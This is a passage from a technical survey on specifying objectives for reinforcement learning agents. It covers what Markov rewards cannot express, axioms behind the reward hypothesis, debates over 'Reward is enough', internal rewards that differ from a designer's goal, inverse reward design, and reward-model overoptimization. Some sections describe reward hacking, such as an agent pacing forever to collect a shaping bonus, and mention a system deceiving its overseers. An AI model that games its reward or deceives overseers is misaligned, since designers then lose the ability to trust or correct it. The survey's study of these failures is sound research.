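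This excludes most rules that aren't weighted sums, except in special cases. One excluded rule ranks policies by their lowest return under any of the rewards. In the three-action problem, if the true reward might be either (0, 3, 1) or (1, 0, 3), the policy with the best worst case is a mixture of b and c. No single Markov reward can express this goal, because the mixture's return would be a weighted average of the returns of b and c and so couldn't exceed both.

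A Markov reward also can't express strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. A single reward for this goal could never reverse the safety reward's ranking, so the two rewards would be an unhackable pair. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on such pairs implies that the single reward would be equivalent to the safety reward, so it couldn't break ties.

Markov rewards also can't express some risk-sensitive tasks. Most people would prefer a certain $900,000 to a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble has a higher average payoff. Economists model this preference as maximizing the average of a concave function of money, such as the logarithm. In a single-step problem, one can take the logarithm of each reward. Over several steps, the logarithm has to apply to the total, and the logarithm of a sum isn't the sum of the logarithms. Whether the next gamble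 is worthwhile may therefore depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward can't take into account.

Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, the return of one is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Rescaling a return this way doesn't change attitudes to risk, so no Markov reward reproduces any of the standard risk-averse functions. Skalse and Abate leave open whether γ must be at least 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. When γ is 0.1, an agent with three actions worth (0, 1, 2) ranks all trajectories as it would if the actions were worth (0, 1, 2.5), because any difference in reward at one step outweighs everything after it. However, neither return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

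The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including ones that can't occur in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, each state can be reached by only one path, so the state already identifies its history. A reward at the last step can therefore depend on everything the agent has earned, which is what the remedy of adding history to the state achieves.

The third type, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does so. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalize them. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. They argue that having to list the states defeats the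 purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in unknown environments. The objection is weaker when the designer has a good simulator, though errors in the simulator may make the list wrong.

Algorithms already exist for some tasks of each of the three types. For instance, if a smooth function combines several returns, training can follow that function's gradient directly. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer would lose by approximating such a task with a Markov reward. Their theorems show that the reward can't order policies exactly as the task does, but the loss may be small.

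### Comparing ways to specify an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a task. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether the first method is at least as expressive as the second for each of the 289 ordered pairs. The table gives examples of what some of these methods can't express.

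| Method | How it evaluates a policy | A task it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Heat exactly one room |
| Reward machine | The same, but rewards also depend on a finite memory of the history | Leave a room eventually, no matter how long it takes |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Do something at the first step that has no lasting effect |
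| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical statement is true, such as "the agent always avoids the fire" | Rank three deterministic policies strictly in an environment without chance |
| Function of the whole trajectory | Expected value of any such function | Reach the goal with a probability of at least 50%, with no preference for more |

The second row holds because a small change in a policy causes only a small change in its discounted return. An agent with any positive probability of leaving a room at each step will eventually leave, so under this task a probability of 0.000001 is a complete success and 0 is a complete failure. Linear temporal logic can express this jump, but it classifies each trajectory only as a success or a failure, so it can't distinguish three levels of quality when each policy produces a single trajectory.

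Even a utility function over histories cannot express the task in the last row. If reaching the goal is worth more than failing, a 90% chance of reaching it has a higher expected value than a 60% chance, but under this task the two are equally good. A designer can express the task by applying a threshold to the expected return, but can then no longer use the standard algorithms for maximizing a sum of rewards.

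Subramani and colleagues find that no method is both highly expressive and easy to optimize. Five methods can each express a task that none of the other four can: reward machines, limit average rewards, linear temporal logic, rewards with a term for the randomness of actions, and nonlinear functions of the expected return. A direct ordering of policies can express every task, but it gives a training algorithm little guidance.

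Some equivalences in expressive power have little practical value. For example, applying an arbitrary function to a trajectory's discounted return is as expressive as using any function of the trajectory. The proof chooses rewards and a discount factor that give every trajectory a different return, much as a decimal number can encode a sequence of digits. The function can then identify the trajectory from its return and assign it any value. But such a function could change wildly with tiny changes in return, which would make it nearly impossible to optimize. Combining several returns can also be as expressive as using any function of the occupancy measure. However, the proof needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 400 rewards for ten states and four actions.

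The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state, and it doesn't measure how hard each method is to optimize. Subramani and colleagues point out that most methods for learning rewards from people assume a Markov reward. When that assumption is wrong, more data can't correct the resulting error. For example, a learner that fits a separate value to each room and action can't represent a preference for heating exactly one room, even with unlimited comparisons and an exact model of how people choose.

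## The reward hypothesis and whether one number is enough

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives over time. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. Some tasks have no Markov reward, but that doesn't settle whether rewards can express goals in general, because a designer can let the reward depend on more history or add rewards up differently.

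Debates about the reward hypothesis often conflate three questions: whether one number can represent a goal, whether people can specify that number, and whether maximizing it produces good behavior. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others.

### Why the hypothesis is ambiguous

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Abel and colleagues showed that, for Markov rewards, it holds if a goal is a single policy but fails if a goal can be any set of acceptable policies.

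"Maximization" is ambiguous too. Suppose one policy earns 3 at the first step and nothing afterward, while another earns 1 at every step. Their discounted sums are 3 and 2 with a discount factor of 0.5, but 3 and 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the ranking reverses. It is also unclear who computes the reward. A cleaning robot may compute it from its own camera, or a designer may have to supply it after seeing a spill that the camera missed.

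Bowling and colleagues define these terms and then find the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They define a goal as a ranking of histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and of lotteries over histories. The environment limits which histories a policy can produce, but it isn't part of the goal. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onward, the lottery over histories it produces is always at least as good as the other's.

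In their definition of maximization, each transition t (a pair of an observation and an action) can have its own reward r(t) and discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. A constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a factor of 1 covers total and average reward, and a factor of 0 marks the end of an episode. The observations can be the agent's or the designer's. If they are the designer's, the agent receives rewards that the designer has already discounted.

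### The four classical axioms

The first four conditions are axioms from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the table, A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, A ~ B means they are equally good, and pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
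| Independence | For any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders them by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique up to positive rescaling and the addition of a constant.

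Completeness requires that any two options be ranked, either one above the other or as equals. Some people find justice and mercy impossible to compare, which is different from finding them equally good. A person who is indifferent between two job offers will take whichever one adds $100, while a person who can't compare them may stay undecided even after the increase. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a scalar reward can't represent incomparable goals or goods with no common measure, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals.

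Transitivity forbids cycles, but a designer who follows a committee's majority vote can end up with one even if every member is consistent. If one member ranks the options X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same third option. Limits on risk can violate this. Suppose a designer wants a taxi to earn as much as possible with at most a 1% chance of an accident. Driving fast earns 10 with a 2% chance of an accident, and driving slowly earns 5 with no chance of one, so the designer prefers driving slowly. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi goes out or stays parked. Driving fast then earns 5 on average with a 1% chance of an accident, while driving slowly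 earns 2.5 on average, so the designer now prefers driving fast.

The same limit violates continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst of three options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose A earns 10 with a 1% chance of an accident, B earns 5 with no chance of one, and C is a guaranteed accident. A is better than B, but adding any chance of C raises the risk above the limit and makes the mixture worse than B, so no probability makes the designer indifferent. Bowling and colleagues also argue that constrained goals violate both axioms, but their two examples conflict because the same history must satisfy the constraint in one and break it in the other.

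Strict priorities also violate continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops this axiom while keeping the other three and a condition that past steps don't matter. The result is a list of rewards that the agent compares in order of priority. But a taxi that put safety strictly first would never accept more risk to go faster, so it would never leave the garage if that were the safest place. With continuity, a designer can still treat an accident as a million times worse than a late arrival.

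Theorists must also choose which kinds of randomness the independence axiom covers. If it covers the agent's own random choices, a random choice between two actions can't be better than both of them, so a bonus for varied behavior violates the axiom. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axioms only to randomness in the environment, so they allow such bonuses.

Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate the classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behavior of someone pursuing it, so mistakes in behavior don't show that the goal is irrational. This reply doesn't cover the taxi's risk limit or the committee's vote, because both are statements of what someone wants.

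### The temporal axiom

The four classical axioms guarantee a utility for each history, but the reward for a step may then depend on everything that came before. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the transition t followed by the lottery A. The axiom requires that for all lotteries A and B and every transition t,

(1/(γ(t) + 1)) (t·A) + (γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1)) B ~ (1/(γ(t) + 1)) (t·B) + (γ(t)/(γ(t) + 1)) A

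Taking expected utilities and multiplying by γ(t) + 1 turns this into

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

Putting the same step before two futures may shrink the gap between their values, but only by a factor γ(t) that depends on that step. When γ(t) is 1, the designer doesn't care which of two equally likely histories the step delays.

If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the equation becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). Calling u(t) the reward r(t) gives the main theorem. A ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if the expected value of a utility of the form

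u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

represents it. The reward is unique up to positive rescaling. The designer can't choose the discount factor separately, because it follows from the ranking. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to the common case in which the discount factor is the same at every step.

A taste for variety violates the temporal axiom. Suppose someone prefers pasta to salad but doesn't want pasta two days in a row. After a pasta dinner, they prefer salad, and this reversal would require a negative γ. The task of heating exactly one of two rooms violates the axiom for the same reason.

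Risk aversion can also violate the axiom. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. The designer values each policy at its average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always adding 1 is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Adding 1 only after receiving 0 makes the total exactly 1 every time, so it is worth 1. The agent therefore has to remember the first amount to follow the best policy.

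Bowling and colleagues attribute a case like this to a violation of the temporal axiom and suggest recording the first amount in the state. A reward can then make the right policy optimal, but it still can't reproduce the designer's whole ranking, because this goal also violates independence. The designer prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but prefers a certain 0 to a coin flip between the two, which is worth 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

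### Other routes from preferences to rewards

Two earlier analyses start from the same four axioms. One of them, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), ranks prospects instead of histories. A prospect is a state together with the policy the agent will follow from there. Pitis objects to ranking histories because it is unclear whether people should judge what happened or what could have happened. For example, if a driver runs a red light and hits nobody, the history is harmless even though the driver's policy is dangerous.

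The main added condition is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank its plans for tomorrow the same way today as it will tomorrow. The resulting discount factor depends on the state and action and may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts the future in the long run.

To show why a fixed discount factor can be too restrictive, Pitis imagines an agent walking forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path. Staying on these paths is worth 100, 0 and 50, respectively, and the agent can jump down a level but can't climb. In a model with one state per path and a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and four routes with jumps give the low path a value of −30 and the middle one −20. Both values are wrong, and they rank the low path below the middle one instead of above it. No fixed discount factor below 1 solves this. For preferences that meet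 the axioms, some reward with a fixed discount factor gives the best policy its correct value, but it may give other policies the wrong values.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, rank trajectories and consider three conditions of increasing strength:

- Memorylessness means that the past never changes which of two futures from the same state is better.
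- Additivity means that the past doesn't change the size of the difference between two futures either.
- Path-obliviousness means that only the starting and final states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics.

The table compares the results. Here u is the utility of everything after the current step.

| What the preferences rank | Added condition | Utility of a step and its future |
|---|---|---|
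| States with policies | Dynamic consistency | r + γu, where γ may exceed 1 |
| Trajectories | Memorylessness | r + mu, where m is any positive number |
| Trajectories | Additivity | r + u |
| Trajectories | Path-obliviousness | r + u, where r is the change in a potential |
| Histories | Temporal γ-indifference | r + γu, where γ lies between 0 and 1 |

Memorylessness therefore doesn't guarantee that an ordinary sum of rewards can represent the preferences. An early injury might halve the value of everything that follows without changing which activities are better. If the state doesn't record the injury, the designer has to assign it a multiplier of 0.5 as well as a reward.

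Bowling and colleagues state that memorylessness is equivalent to their axiom if γ can be any number greater than or equal to 0. Strictly, γ has to be greater than 0, because γ = 0 makes all futures after that step equally good and so erases differences that memorylessness would preserve.

### Combining people with different patience

A household robot may have to serve two people, one more patient than the other. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that combining goals with different time preferences can require a reward that depends on history. Its main example is a person who values both work and play and adds up the returns from each. Work gives a reward of 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9, and play gives 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5.

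| Plan | Return from work | Return from play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 2.70 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 2.43 | 0.75 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the person faces the same choice tomorrow, so they play again and end up with the worst plan in the table.

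The theorem behind the example requires each goal and the combined ranking to satisfy the four classical axioms and dynamic consistency. The combined ranking must also be indifferent between two options whenever all the individual goals are. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights. After one step, each goal discounts its future by its own factor, but the combined goal has only one factor, which would have to equal both 0.9 and 0.5.

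Weights that depend on history avoid the contradiction. After each day, the person multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor, so on the second day the weights are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working forever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the person works as planned. The person has to remember only one number for each goal, not the whole history.

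The drawback is that the first day's preferences determine everything that follows. As a compromise, Pitis suggests moving the weights partway back toward current preferences at each step. In one calculation, the person gradually comes to value occasional play. With full commitment, they play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. If they keep 90% of the old weights at each step, they play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. The axioms don't determine how much later preferences should count.

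The impossibility disappears if all the goals share a discount factor. A designer could impose one, but that would disregard how patient the people actually are.

### "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, make a different claim. The four researchers, all at DeepMind and Sutton among them, propose that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. They separate this from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express every goal. Their own claim is about the abilities that arise when an agent pursues any one of many goals. The argument has four steps:

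- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and cumulative reward can represent a wide variety of goals.
- In a rich environment, earning a lot of reward takes many abilities. A squirrel that minimizes its hunger has to recognize nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves.
- An agent that maximizes reward well in such an environment therefore has those abilities.
- A sufficiently powerful agent can learn to maximize reward through trial and error.

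The third step is close to a tautology, since an agent that earns a reward must have whatever abilities the reward requires. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) therefore calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". The fourth step has more content, and Silver and colleagues support it with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess from a reward for winning, though they acknowledge that such environments are far narrower than the natural world. They don't guarantee how much experience learning would take, so a failed attempt wouldn't refute the conjecture.

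*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that reward maximization can't account for knowledge, language or imitation. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts that it may produce some abilities, including knowledge and imitation, but rejects the assumption that the reward is a single number. Animals, for example, have to balance hunger, thirst and pain, and the relative value their brains give to food and water changes with their needs.

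### An outcome that no weighted sum selects

Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can miss some reasonable compromises. In the standard example, a designer has two objectives and three possible outcomes, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on those objectives. No outcome is at least as good as another on both objectives, and a designer who wants balance may prefer (0.4, 0.4). But any weighted sum with nonnegative weights, at least one of them positive, ranks (1, 0) or (0, 1) above it.

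If one objective has weight w and the other has weight 1 − w, the outcomes score w, 1 − w and 0.4. Since w and 1 − w can't both be below 0.5, one of the unbalanced outcomes always scores higher than the balanced one.

Defenders of scalar reward can answer that the number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the designer scores each outcome by the lower of its two values, the scores are 0, 0 and 0.4, and (0.4, 0.4) wins. This utility is nonlinear but still one number, and Silver and colleagues explicitly include risk-averse utilities in what rewards can represent. The answer works for a single choice with no randomness, because numbers can reproduce any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes, even one that puts safety strictly first.

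If random choices are allowed, the answer depends on what the designer means by balance. A coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. A designer who cares only about averages therefore has no reason to choose (0.4, 0.4), and the counterexample matters only to a designer who also cares about individual outcomes. If the two numbers measure the recovery of two patients, for example, every coin flip leaves one patient with no recovery. Scoring each outcome by its lower value captures this concern, because either result of the flip scores 0, while (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4.

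A designer might instead rank policies by their lowest average return, which gives the coin flip 0.5 and each of its sides 0. This ranking violates independence, so no single Markov reward can express it.

If an agent collects the two objectives over several steps, the reward for each step has to be the increase in the lower total. A step that adds (0, 1) earns 1 if the agent has already collected (1, 0), but nothing if it has just started. The state therefore has to include the running totals.

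### What this leaves open for safety

Even when a suitable number exists, people may be unable to write it down. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward and discount factors from a ranking that satisfies their axioms, but someone still has to supply the ranking. To place an outcome on a scale between the best and the worst, a person has to name the probability at which a gamble between those two would be just as good. With ten observations and four actions, there are 40 transitions, each with a reward and a discount factor, so the ranking has to determine 80 numbers, and realistic tasks have far more.

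Vamplew and colleagues expect several rewards to be easier to specify than one number that captures everything. They note that the engineers of a self-driving car would have to weigh travel time and energy use against harm to passengers, pedestrians, animals and property, although most engineers are neither ethicists nor lawyers.

Using several rewards doesn't remove the problem, because the agent still needs a rule for trading them off, and any objective that nobody lists is still missing. But separate rewards preserve information that a single number loses. If the single reward is the minimum of two scores, for example, a reward of 0.4 could come from (0.4, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.9). An agent that tracks the objectives separately can show people what each option would sacrifice and adapt quickly when their priorities change.

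Such an agent can also recognize a trade-off it has never faced. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could ask a person or shut down safely. But they acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers, and that separate objectives wouldn't guarantee control over it.

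An agent that maximizes its reward may still not behave well. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. It might learn to navigate beaches, use vehicles, persuade people to help and build a corporation. The reward is a single number that a designer can define in one line. If the conjecture about learning is right, maximizing it could also produce great intelligence, but that would not make the agent's behavior good for people who value anything besides pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues compare this example to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

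Silver and colleagues argue that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities, and they present this as a reason for optimism about building general intelligence. But if they are right, there is also a safety concern, because an agent's competence would be little evidence that its designer had chosen the right reward.

Silver and colleagues allow an agent's internal reward to differ from the designer's goal, as long as it serves that goal. Similarly, evolution selects for reproduction, yet animals pursue food, water and company.

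## When the agent's reward should differ from the designer's goal

A designer who can write the goal down exactly may still do better by giving the agent a different reward, although most of the theory of proxies treats such a difference as a mistake. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) study this choice of reward with evolution in the role of the designer.

### The optimal reward problem

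Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as a search for the reward

r* = argmax over r ∈ 𝓡 of E_{M ~ P} E_{h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(h) ]

The designer chooses a reward r from a set 𝓡 for an agent A with a given learning algorithm. The agent spends its lifetime in an environment M, drawn from a distribution P, where it learns from r and tries to maximize it. The history h is everything that happens during that lifetime. The fitness function F, which only the designer uses, scores h by the designer's goal.

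F covers the agent's whole lifetime, so time the agent wastes while learning lowers r's score, even if the agent's final policy is excellent. If 𝓡 includes fitness itself as a reward, r* by definition does at least as well.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent lives in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and these corners differ between environments. Each time the agent eats, it gains 1 point of fitness and stops being hungry for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

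The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state from experience, over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. This one led to the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many rewards led to higher fitness than the best one based on hunger alone, and all of those that did penalized thirst. With the penalty, drinking raises the agent's reward immediately instead of only after the walk back to the food. Fitness peaked when a hungry agent's reward was 0.04 lower if it was also thirsty. Some other rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent ate too little.

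### Bounded agents

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attribute such results to the agent's limits. An agent may plan only a few steps ahead, lack the memory to track its surroundings, or have too little time to learn. A reward that differs from the designer's goal can partly compensate for these limits.

For example, suppose an agent stands at one end of a corridor, ten steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The agent looks one step ahead, takes the action with the highest immediate reward and breaks ties at random. If only the goal gives a reward, both directions look equally good until the agent is next to the goal, so it wanders and takes 91 steps on average to arrive, counting steps into the end wall, which leave it in place. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each step toward the goal except the last, the agent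 walks straight there in ten steps.

Sorg and colleagues varied the agent's planning depth in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one, and a new worm appeared elsewhere whenever the agent ate it. From the worst position, the agent had to look eight steps ahead to see that it could eat. The designer wanted the agent to eat as many worms as possible. The alternative rewards added a bonus for actions that the agent hadn't recently taken in the same state, which encouraged it to search systematically.

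At intermediate depths, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference at depth 0, where the agent acted at random whatever its reward, or at depth 8 or more, where the agent already behaved optimally with the designer's goal as its reward.

Other experiments gave the agent unlimited planning depth but a faulty picture of its environment. The table shows worms eaten per 1,000 steps. In the first row, the comparison agent can't see the worm from a distance either, but it keeps track of where it has looked since it last ate. In the other two rows, the comparison agent is the best one that avoids the troublesome cells.

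| Limitation | Goal as reward | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the worm until it reaches it | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Can't tell two cells of a dark room apart | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Ignores that a fan blows it away from the worm | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first row, the agent whose reward was the designer's goal did far worse than one that moved at random, which ate 6 worms per 1,000 steps. Its model kept predicting food where the agent had found some before, so the agent got stuck. In the other two rows, the best reward penalized the agent for visiting places where its model made poor predictions, and the agent learned to avoid them.

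The advantage of a reward that differs from the designer's goal disappears as the agent's limits are removed. Sorg (2011) argues in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that if the designer could choose from all possible agents, the best one that uses the goal as its reward would already achieve the highest possible expected fitness, so no other reward could improve on it. However, the gain doesn't shrink steadily as agents become less limited, because an agent can also be too limited to benefit.

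### A hackable reward can be the better one

In the corridor, the altered reward and the goal form a hackable pair. With a discount factor of 0.9, and without normalizing returns, they rank these two policies in opposite orders:

| Policy | Return under the altered reward | Return under the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 2.23 | 0.39 |
| Turn back one step before the goal and pace back and forth forever | 2.39 | 0 |

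The altered reward still serves the one-step agent far better than the designer's goal does. The agent never turns back, because stepping away from the goal earns no immediate reward. A hackable reward isn't necessarily bad, because its value to the designer depends on which policies a particular agent reaches, while hackability depends on which policies exist.

The same reward fails once the agent looks three steps ahead. From the last cell before the goal, finishing at once is worth 1. Stepping back, stepping forward again and then finishing is worth 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.08. The agent steps back, makes the same calculation when it returns, and never finishes. Looking further ahead doesn't help with this reward, whereas with the original reward an agent that looked ten steps ahead would have walked straight to the goal.

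Potential shaping would avoid this trap, but the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, so finding it means solving the task. Singh and colleagues also point out that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which helps little if the agent can't reach that policy. The agent that couldn't see the worm needed to keep exploring for its whole life, and no shaping bonus produces such a lasting change.

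Sorg gives a more extreme example of a reward that suits one lifetime but not a longer one. An agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to another corner and use it to catch a fish worth 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. In lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. The best reward for these lifetimes strongly favors worms and heavily penalizes fish, which reverses the designer's ranking. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favors fish and penalizes eating worms. An agent with the reward chosen for 25,000 steps would keep eating worms however long it lived.

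A reward chosen this way therefore comes with a guarantee only for the agent, environments and lifetime used in the search. A designer who gives the agent more planning depth or more time has to repeat the search, or at least check that the old reward still works.

### Learning the agent's reward

Trying thousands of rewards one by one is impractical in larger problems. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead use gradient ascent on the designer's return to adjust the reward while the agent is acting.

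*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) trains a policy to increase the sum of the task's reward and a learned extra reward, called the intrinsic reward. It updates the intrinsic reward to increase the task's reward alone. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), the intrinsic reward can depend on the agent's entire history. It is trained to maximize total task reward over a lifetime of many episodes, so it can encourage exploration that increases task reward only in later episodes.

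*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) includes an example in which the reward changes with the learner's progress. The learner starts by choosing all actions with equal probability. At each update, the worst action still in use receives the lowest reward, and the learner stops choosing it.

Rewards that keep adapting may be less likely to go wrong when the agent improves, but adapting them requires a measure of the designer's goal. If that measure is itself a proxy, the search for better rewards will favor those that exploit its errors, which is the original problem of reward misspecification. Sorg sets this difficulty aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences, while acknowledging that they often don't. For example, someone might reward a self-driving car for reaching its destination and penalize crashes, then find it driving on the shoulder.

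### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a case where the designer, rather than the agent, is limited. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She has never thought about lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava the first time it encounters it.

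Their remedy is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is likelier to write a proxy if it leads to behavior with a high true return in the training environment. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. Let w be the true weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average feature totals when a robot acts on w̃ in the training environment. The probability of writing w̃ is then proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule gives

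P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. The robot divides by it to measure how good the chosen proxy would be compared with the alternatives if w were the true reward.

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava total is zero under every proxy, so the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the robot's initial beliefs about the weights are independent, its belief about the lava weight does not change, even if the designer set that weight to 0. The robot still updates its beliefs about dirt and grass, because the proxy affects how the robot crosses them in training.

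Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead approximate it, using either a random sample of proxies or a formula from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. In the second method, the robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training, then treats that behavior as β demonstrations by an expert.

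The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives through the lava as before, while one that plans for the worst case takes a detour. In preliminary tests, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, probably because a single sampled reward rarely contained the worst value for every kind of terrain.

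The main experiments used grids with no lava in training and 5% lava in testing, and measured how often the robot entered it. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain in training, but in testing one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each cell. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. All the methods did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could misclassify lava as the target.

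These results depend on a simulated designer whose errors follow a simple model, and on true rewards that the robot can represent as weighted sums. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test human designers, who may make the same mistake repeatedly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows more general true rewards, but the robot still needs a prior over them and a practical way to update it. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses valuable things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. The researchers suggest having the robot ask the designer in such cases.

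The robot must also know which environment the designer had in mind. If it wrongly believes that the designer tested the reward around lava, it will treat the missing penalty as evidence that lava is safe. Marklund and colleagues exclude this kind of evidence when they calculate how much information a safe proxy needs. They assume that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment where the agent will act. A designer who adjusts the proxy in that same environment violates this assumption, so their bound doesn't directly apply.

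## What the theorems say about language model training

Comparing the theorems with language model training requires measuring true reward, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. Later measurements built on their 2022 curves of true reward against optimization strength, and many use the same design.

### Two curves with a peak

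The stand-in, known as the gold model, had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer to a prompt as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's score as the true reward.

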